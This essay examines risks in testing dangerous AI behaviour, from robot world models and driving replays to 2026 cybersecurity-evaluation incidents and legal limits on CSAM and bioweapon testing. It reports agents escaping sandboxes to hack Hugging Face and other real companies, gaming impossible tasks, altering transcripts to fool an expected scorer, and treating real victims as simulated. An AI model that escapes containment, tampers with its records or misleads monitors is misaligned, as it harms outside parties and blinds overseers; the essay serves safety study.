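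The repaired model also raised more false alarms. In one of the four runs, the share of failures it missed fell from 80% to 30%, but the share of successes it wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. If those rates carried over to a robot that fails in 10 of every 1,000 attempts, the repair would reduce missed failures from 8 to 3 per 1,000 attempts but increase false alarms from about 307 to 376.

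| | Standard training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged, out of 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Successes flagged, out of 990 | 307 | 376 |

The repaired model would catch most of the failures, but fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. Someone would have to watch about 383 flagged clips to find seven real failures. On another group of tasks, the model missed 2.5% of failures, but only because it also rated 99% of the successes as failures.

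The repair also needs real failures. Xu and colleagues had to let the robot carry out the altered actions and record what happened, which is acceptable when it is handling a cup but not when it could injure a patient or a pedestrian. Failures that occurred naturally while a policy ran were much less useful. With the same number of failures and the same amount of training, the model's average ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.014 when it learned from natural failures and by 0.124 when it learned from deliberately altered actions. Developers can therefore make imagined queries more accurate by executing the kind of dangerous behaviour that those queries were meant to avoid.

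A simulation is more convincing when it shows a danger than when it shows none. The Gemini Robotics Team used its video model for red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking an AI system into harmful behaviour to find and record it. The researchers edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and simulated how the robot would respond. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop as instructed even though scissors were lying on it. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This test would easily have exposed a false alarm, but it couldn't reveal dangers the simulator had missed, because the researchers wouldn't have known to recreate them.

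### Where predictions drift

Hansen and Wang (2026) report in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that world models make most of their mistakes in situations that were rare in their training data. Their model, trained on 200 simulated tasks, made several kinds of error. Given an unfamiliar maze, it could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. It could also ignore the agent's actions, or let a ball in Pong jump back into play after a point. A person judging a clip with one of these errors might give a sensible answer about something that could never happen.

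Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfAL-WM* that errors within a clip tend to cluster around the robot's arms, the objects it handles, points of contact and partly hidden objects. Many accidents begin in the same places. In one of the Gemini team's videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

Errors also build up over time, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. The Gemini simulations lasted only eight seconds. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how a robot training inside a world model can also learn actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. They limit this by starting imagined runs from recorded moments partway through a task and keeping them short. The same kind of error could affect ReQueST, since a search for the highest predicted reward may also find flaws in the world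 model.

Small physical details can decide whether an action is safe, and *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that video models often get their effects wrong. The study gave 11 models pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box a few millimetres on either side of the point where it would fall off a table. A model passed a pair only if its videos showed the right outcome for both pictures. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but the best model passed only 18.3%. A model can do worse than chance because it fails every pair for which it predicts the same outcome twice.

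The pictures contained enough information to predict the outcome. When the researchers moved an object by equal steps, a model that answered in text changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that changed the outcome and only 15% of those that didn't. The best video model passed 73.7% of pairs once the prompt stated what would happen, so it could often draw a fall but couldn't work out when one should happen. Of the 300 "real-world" pictures, 241 were edited or staged. The cases were also deliberately borderline, though those are the cases where a developer would most want a person's judgement.

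### Warning signs of a wrong prediction

A world model would be safer to use if it could indicate which of its predictions were unreliable. Hansen and Wang tested three signals for this. One measures how much a prediction varies when it is repeated with different random noise. Each signal tracked the actual error well, with a correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude. All the tasks were simulated, and the result may not hold for larger models or real robots.

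Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to estimate the probability that each small patch of its video is accurate. If *q* is the estimate and *y* is 1 for an accurate patch and 0 for an inaccurate one, one version of their training method penalises the model by $(q-y)^2$. For a patch that is accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is

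$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$$

This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, so the model does best when it reports the true probability. The method turns the estimates into a coloured overlay that could show a person which parts of a clip to ignore. In tests on a real robot, the method also helped to detect unfamiliar conditions.

These signals measure whether the picture is right, not whether the outcome is right. A cup that ends up two centimetres to the left may count as a large visual error but make no difference to safety, while a hairline gap between a gripper and a cup handle covers only a few pixels but may mean the grasp has failed. Measures based on disagreement between repeated predictions can also miss a mistake that all the predictions share. A model with a strong optimism bias could easily predict a successful grasp every time, even if the real robot would drop the cup.

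It is also unclear what to do with a clip when the model is uncertain about it. If developers discard it, people never judge the unfamiliar behaviour. Hansen and Wang instead have the agent carry out the behaviour with the highest predicted error so that the model can learn from it. With 50 real runs per task, this raised performance on unfamiliar tasks from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.362 they achieved with recordings of people or experts. This works well in a game, but near a real cliff the agent would be trying the behaviour whose outcome the model was least able to predict.

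### Dangers that a viewer can't see coming

People can misjudge a clip even when it is accurate. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise when behaviour is or is becoming unsafe. That assumption held in their apple arena, where contractors could see the agent approaching the edge.

When a gripper holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the cup looks as safe in the last frame before the gripper opens as it did a minute earlier. Recordings of safe carrying contain no near-misses to label, so people will rate every frame as good, and their ratings won't show that opening the gripper would break the cup. A weakening grip might give some warning, but only if the clip shows the force on the cup as well as the camera image.

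A sudden danger may also be harder for the system to find. The system searches for informative clips by making small changes to a sequence of actions and following those that raise or lower the predicted reward. Near an edge, each step changes the reward a little, but with the cup, most small changes would have no effect until one opened the gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that sudden rewards make this kind of search harder, though their own reward models for such rewards were too poor to test this.

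They also point out that staying close to safe behaviour might be enough to protect the cup, but fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal. In the arena with movable blocks, the agent had to pass the blocks to reach the apples, so it needed to learn specifically that touching the blocks was bad.

Those blocks controlled the agent's reward, and a viewer could see when the agent pushed them. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may interfere with their own rewards in ways that people can't recognise. For example, a warehouse robot might stack boxes correctly while its software altered the file that recorded its score. People watching a video of the robot would see nothing wrong and approve it, and the reward model would learn to rate the tampering highly. Asking more people wouldn't help, because they would all see the same video. Rahtz and colleagues call for more progress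 on "scalable oversight", meaning methods that help people judge behaviour they couldn't evaluate unaided.

### Hypothetical and real choices

Even someone who understands a clip may react to it differently than they would to a real event. Psychologists have studied this difference with versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five by harming one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) first asked people about hypothetical dilemmas with human victims. Some participants then faced a choice that seemed real, in which five mice would receive an electric shock unless the participant redirected it to a single mouse. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Others only imagined this choice. *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys* (Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant, 2018) gives the total number of participants as 208.

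In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, about 34% of those who imagined the choice would have let the five mice receive the shock, compared with 16% of those who thought it was real. According to the abstract, people's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did, but did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the real decision.

Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that, besides making the choice real, the experiment replaced the usual victims with mice and the usual harm with electric shocks. They also note that it wasn't the first comparison of its kind. Someone's views on killing a person may not predict how they would treat a mouse, even if both cases are hypothetical. The difference between 34% and 16% is better evidence of how real and hypothetical choices differ, because both groups considered the same choice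 about mice.

Bialek (2019) rejects the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about moral decisions. In a reply to their critics, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) again point to their shock experiment, in which people more often chose the smaller total harm when they thought the choice was real. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* questions the common practice of interpreting action in such experiments as a sign of one kind of moral reasoning and inaction as a sign of another. A person might redirect a shock for many reasons, so the experiment is clearer evidence of what people did than of why they did it.

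Annotators, however, judge what somebody else does and aren't responsible for the result. The closest evidence comes from *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), which compared judgements of hypothetical decisions with judgements of decisions that people were really making in a laboratory. It tested whether the role of the person making the decision affected how others judged it. In a familiar but hypothetical setting, the effect of role was the reverse of that in the standard trolley problem, but this reversal didn't occur with the real decisions. Judgements of other people's behaviour can therefore also depend on whether the behaviour is real.

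Whether the driving is real or simulated probably matters little for the simplest safety labels. People have no obvious reason to answer differently about whether a car has left the road because the car is simulated. Simulation could matter more in a moral dilemma, such as when the car must either hit a dog or brake so hard that the vehicle behind might crash into it. The two DROPJ labellers nearly always agreed about unsafe clips, but both were judging simulations, so their agreement doesn't show how they would have judged real driving. A direct test would show people the same footage and tell half of them that it was real.

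Judgements of simulated behaviour may be more reliable when the simulation is more detailed. *What we say and what we do* reports that people's real moral choices could contradict their hypothetical ones, but that the two moved closer together when researchers gave more context for the hypothetical choices. Annotators may therefore judge a realistic video more accurately than a one-line description, but the video would also expose them to more disturbing material.

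### Replaying a driver's takeover

When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car to keep people safe, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. Companies that test these cars can use counterfactual replay to estimate whether the takeover was necessary. Engineers load the recorded scene up to the takeover, let the driving software continue in simulation, and see whether the car hits anything.

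Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, used this method in its report to California regulators for September 2014 to November 2015. Over about 424,000 miles, the company counted 69 times when the driver took over for safety reasons. In the replays, 13 of these ended in contact with another object, including two with traffic cones.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo, 2020) is a larger analysis, covering 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, and 65,000 miles without them. It reports 47 collisions or other contacts, but 29 of these happened only in simulation, so most of the count depends on the simulations being accurate.

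The hardest part is predicting what other people would have done. The simplest simulation replays their recorded movements exactly, but those movements were partly a response to the takeover. If the safety driver braked and the car behind slowed, a replay without the braking should not assume that the car behind still slows. Fixed movements can also produce crashes that an alert driver would have avoided. Waymo's 2020 analysis therefore used models of how human drivers try to avoid a collision.

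The result can depend heavily on the assumed reaction time. In an invented example, a self-driving car pulls out and blocks the road 30 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 54 kilometres an hour, or 15 metres a second. The driver can slow down by 7.5 metres per second every second.

| Assumption about the other driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Continues as before | Crash at 54 km/h |
| Brakes after 1.5 seconds | Crash at 38 km/h |
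| Brakes after 1 second | Stops just in time |

The self-driving car does the same thing in all three cases. An engineer who assumes that other drivers are attentive would record no crash, even though only another driver's reaction prevented one.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a learned world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive environments. Engineers can use it to explore what would have happened if a car had driven differently, even on a route the original cameras didn't record. This gives them more freedom than replaying a fixed recording, but the model has to predict the scene as well as other people's behaviour. The evidence of optimism bias in robotics is therefore a reason to test it on real crashes.

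Waymo can also compare its simulations with a growing record of real driving. A 2025 analysis by Kusano and colleagues used crashes that occurred over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Those miles include no takeovers to replay, because nobody was at the wheel to prevent a crash.

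## What happens when a closed test reaches the real world?

A simulated robot can't hurt anyone, but language-model agents are tested on real computers running real software. Such an agent is a language model that types commands into a computer, reads the results and keeps working by itself, sometimes for days. To find out safely what it can do, developers isolate the test computers from everything else. The results don't depend on a learned simulator's predictions, but if the isolation fails, a practice attack becomes a real one, as happened to several developers in 2026.

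### Why developers stage attacks

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI explains that it measures a model's hacking ability before release to decide which safeguards the model needs. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through a particular security flaw. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses exercises in which an agent must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Both companies run these tests without the safeguards that block hacking in their public products, because those safeguards would hide what the model can do. The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the attack from reaching other systems.

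These tests are evaluations, so nobody is using them to teach a reward model which attacks are acceptable. A program scores each attempt, and people use the scores to judge how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. They can also review the transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts, after the tests ended.

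The risk still arises as it does with queries, because someone has the agent produce dangerous behaviour in order to assess it. An attack in a sound sandbox resembles a hypothetical query because it can't affect outsiders, but if the sandbox leaks, the attack can affect them, as an executed query can.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to have no access to the internet or to one another. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some found that they could use it to leave messages and reach the internet. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its partner Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than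 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The trouble began with tasks that are impossible because the agent has to attack a program through a flaw that can't be exploited. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

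The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without a genuine attack. But they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report emphasises a search for solutions. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed.

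The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account belonging to a customer of one outside company and broke into software that a customer of another was running. None of these organisations had any part in the test. The agents later compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI says its customers' data weren't affected.

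OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. Its own evidence makes the behaviour look less unusual. Training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and this kind of probing became more common during one training run. Agents had also been leaving messages for one another since May.

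People also had chances to intervene, but the power to stop a run is little help to overseers who don't recognise what they are seeing. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, as KQED reports, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

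Judging the behaviour afterwards was also difficult. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also restricted them to a range of dates that excluded the later compromise of its own systems.

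### Four incidents with Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. All four occurred in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

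| Model | What it reached | Who bore the harm | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | An outside party's machine | That party, and a person whose personal information the model read | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | The company and its users, whose data the model downloaded and altered | Real, but part of the exercise |
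| Claude Mythos 5 | A public library of software, where it published a malicious package | The owners of 15 systems that installed it, including a security company whose database the model entered | Simulated |
| Internal research model | A company's web application | That company | Simulated, until the model recognised it as real and stopped |

The task in the Opus 4.6 run was also impossible, because the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times. An agent that can't complete or leave a test has more reason to look outside it.

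By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations. Neither had noticed the activity, so people learned of it only from the transcripts.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

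Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it had relied too much on what Claude said about its own beliefs. It still thinks a properly closed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

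### How a model's view of the test changes what it does

The evidence for the revised explanation comes largely from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the incident it clearly did so in its reasoning for only about 1% of the results.

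Anthropic then restarted the model from recorded points in the transcript, changed the evidence and recorded what it did next. When restarted just before it committed to publishing the package, the model said the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in about 88% when there were stronger signs of a real system. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route.

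Opus 4.7 had already described its target as real, so Anthropic tested whether permission mattered more.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% |

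Most of the remaining activity under the notice was reading pages or data. For this model, a clear prohibition worked much better than proof that the company existed.

These experiments show the danger of telling an agent that everything is simulated. If it still believes this when it reaches the real internet, it may treat real victims as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 mistook the security companies' scanners for scripted actors. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

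But an agent that recognises a test can also make the results misleading. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, and this time it was right. The rate of harm in such a test is therefore

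$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{treats it as fake}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{treats it as fake})$$

In a hypothetical example, a model treats 60% of tests as fake and causes harm in half of those, so its harm rate in testing is 30%. If it mistakes only 2% of real situations for fake ones and otherwise behaves the same way, its harm rate in use is 1%. If it mistakes 80% of them, the rate is 40%. Nobody can tell from the test result alone which rate to expect.

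The ranking of models is uncertain too. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, yet it caused severe harm in 22% of runs, less often than either of the newer models. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the scenario tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Recognising a test can instead make a model behave better than it would in use. Anthropic considers this a risk for future audits, but these experiments don't measure how often it happens. They do show that a model's answers can depend on the stated audience. When Anthropic described a question to Mythos 5 as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world harm rose from 13% to 27%.

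The OpenAI agents went further and tried to change their transcripts. They expected a scorer to read them, so they developed a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All those they found were small trials, though the researchers might have missed subtler ones. A reviewer who reads such a transcript may be judging behaviour that never took place.

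A more realistic test would reduce both kinds of error, but only by making it harder for the model to distinguish the test from the real world. If the barrier between them then failed, the model would have even less evidence of the failure. Clear limits on what the model may touch help in either case, because it can follow them without determining whether its surroundings are real.

### What developers changed

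Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and testers should check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable in principle and have a monitor that can end a run. Instructions must list what the model may attack and state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An order still applies when a mistake in configuring the sandbox makes such a claim false.

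It is less clear how long an order remains effective. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. After three more turns, it stopped in only 40%. The incident itself lasted nearly 1,900 actions. An order at the start might work better, since the model was already on a harmful course when it received the reminder, but testers can't rely on instructions alone.

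Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, and reports that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which blocks risky actions in a public coding product, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which had led the monitor to the same conclusion.

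Changes to training may help too. Anthropic had deliberately made some training tasks impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out when training the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. This result also comes from simulated scenarios.

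OpenAI has tightened its network restrictions, moved high-risk agents to better isolated machines and expanded its monitoring of their reasoning. Serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public coding agent could cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but tests of a model's full hacking ability deliberately leave out many of those protections.

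Most of this evidence comes from replaying old incidents or running new simulations, so it shows that the changes address known failures. To learn about unknown failures, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

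### Who answers for the harm

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replies that it is being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No ruling on the allegations had been reported by early December.

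A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded transparency from OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania's attorney general says the company "released" the experimental model. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage as an internal prototype it never intended to release. If that is right, rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would have applied too late to protect Hugging Face.

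Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI can point out that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Evidence for Bonta's view includes the alert on 27 June and the loss of administrator control that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, two days before it restarted the tests.

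## What if producing the example is itself harmful?

A sealed test environment can stop an agent from attacking outsiders, but some outputs are illegal or dangerous as soon as they exist. The clearest cases are sexual images of children and technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

A developer can't generate sexual images of children for people to label, because generating them is itself harmful. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt contrast these images, which cause harm when they are created, with other synthetic content that causes harm only when someone shares it. The images often show real children, and the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 says offenders use them for grooming and blackmail.

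The harm is hardest to identify when an image shows no real child and a computer deletes it before anyone sees it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, states in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that UK law makes no exception for invented children. Replacing the annotator with an automatic classifier would spare a person the distress of looking at the image, but the developer would still have created it.

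### Legal risk in the United States

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has studied what the law means for developers who want to test their models. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse images as free speech but not others, such as faked pornography of teenage girls. A tester can't rely on that protection, because nobody can tell which kind an image is until the model has made it. Prosecutors also read the law broadly. AEI's *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that one federal statute covers "a visual depiction of any kind", even a cartoon. The Justice Department has said it will pursue anyone who possesses, produces or distributes AI-generated abuse images.

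In September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who tested whether models could generate child sexual abuse material (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Arkansas law made an exception for such testing, but a state can't shield anyone from federal prosecution. Individuals may also be at risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) lists developers, researchers and company representatives among those who could face criminal charges for providing a model.

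Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect genuine testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could instead publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Private agreements with individual companies wouldn't scale.

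One objection is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would stop a stranger from claiming the exemption, but it wouldn't stop an employee from abusing it. Any measure that seems to help large technology companies also faces political resistance. According to Stanford HAI's page on Riana Pfefferkorn, she called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. The Senate has passed the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, but its stated purpose is to limit liability for storing abuse material for law enforcement, not for testing models.

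### The UK scheme for authorised testers

British law is stricter than US law on AI child abuse images. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that a US ruling on such images would fail in Britain. But Britain has gone further towards letting people test for them. On 12 November 2025, the UK government proposed in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* to let ministers authorise such testing by AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online.

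Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the bill then before Parliament already had a clause allowing authorised testing for child abuse material. The November amendments extended it to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming children. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), and the testing provisions, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force two months later.

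| Question | What the two sections provide |
|---|---|
| Who may test? | Anyone the Secretary of State authorises |
| What may they do? | Activities in the course of, or in connection with, testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone built or adapted it to do so |
| Which offences does the defence cover? | A fixed list, including making and possessing indecent images of children; ministers can change the list |
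| What safeguards apply? | Left to regulations and to the conditions of each authorisation |
| What if a tester breaks the conditions? | Ministers may suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and regulations may create offences punishable with a fine |

These provisions let a minister write regulations that would create the defence, and Parliament must approve those regulations, as Lord Hanson confirmed in the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). There was no sign of any such regulations by early December 2026. Until they exist, nobody can use the new defence, including a developer who generates an abuse image to test a model.

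The safeguards were also not yet in place. AISI said it would work with the Home Office and outside experts on rules to stop material leaking, set limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. It expects only a few organisations to receive authorisation.

An authorised test would still create the images. Suppose a safeguard fails in 2% of attempts and a developer wants to know whether a new version has cut that to 1%. By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about 2,300 attempts with each version, which would produce about 70 illegal images in total. Someone would have to store them securely or destroy them, and if they were destroyed, nobody could check the result later. A bare count would also be misleading. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* warns that a higher number of harmful outputs may simply reflect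 wider testing or better detection.

Seventy images in a sealed store are few compared with the 3,512 that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a single dark-web forum in one month. If the test led to an effective safeguard, producing the seventy images could easily be worthwhile. But AISI cautions that pre-release checks can't fully prevent misuse, especially of models that offenders can download and alter on their own computers.

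### Testing the parts separately

Without permission to test directly, most companies have had to rely on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". One method is to test the relevant abilities separately. Thorn, a charity that develops technology against child sexual abuse, reasons that a model can produce sexual images of children if it can draw both a child and a nude adult. A tester can check both abilities without creating an abuse image.

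This test is much better for raising suspicion than for measuring risk. Any general image generator that can draw both will fail, so the test can't show which of two such models is more dangerous, or by how much.

Removing one ingredient from the training data may not work either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about early results from a model trained after about 94% of the images of a concept, such as children, had been removed from its data. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The glasses were a harmless stand-in for something the researchers couldn't legally generate. The result shows that a model can still combine ideas after most of the pictures of one are removed, but not how readily the same model would make the illegal combination.

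A harmless stand-in also can't test a refusal. A good safeguard should allow a request for a picture of a child wearing glasses, so getting that picture doesn't show whether the safeguard would block an abuse image. Testing that requires someone to try the prohibited request, which produces an illegal image if the safeguard fails.

Thorn faces a similar obstacle with its own models. If one performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if the law were clearer. Other companies publish little about their methods. Anthropic said that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how.

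### Questions about dangerous knowledge

A developer could ask a model for a complete procedure for making a biological weapon and check whether it would work. A layperson can't tell a working procedure from a plausible wrong one, so a specialist has to check it, and the developer is left with a text that may itself be dangerous to keep.

The specialist's grades make the document more dangerous. Suppose a model writes 20 procedures and only one would work. A thief who steals the ungraded answers has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right one, while a thief who steals the graded answers knows which to use. The grades give the thief the same information the developer needs. Keeping only the grades would leave little to steal, but then nobody could recheck a grade or train a safeguard on the answers. The threat can also come from inside the company, as when OpenAI's own test agents broke into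 some of its research systems in 2026.

Proxy questions avoid much of this harm by testing knowledge that is related to the hazard but less dangerous. The best-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, was introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is close to or is part of something hazardous, then removed sensitive and export-controlled information so that they could publish the set. A program marks the answers, and because the model only chooses a letter, the test produces no new instructions.

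Li and colleagues also meant WMDP to measure "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Their method cut one model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. If the questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, the model lost most of its hazardous knowledge of biology and little of its other knowledge.

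But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the supposedly deleted abilities by briefly training such a model on ten unrelated examples. The model had still held the knowledge when it was scoring near the level of guessing. A low score therefore shows only that a model doesn't give the right answers under the test's conditions, and someone who can retrain the model can change those conditions.

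### From multiple choice to the laboratory

By 2025, developers were using harder proxies. Many concern practical laboratory problems, because someone can know facts about a virus without being able to work with one. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about such problems. Expert virologists correctly answered 22% of questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. For its GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI also used questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, which a model is unlikely to have memorised.

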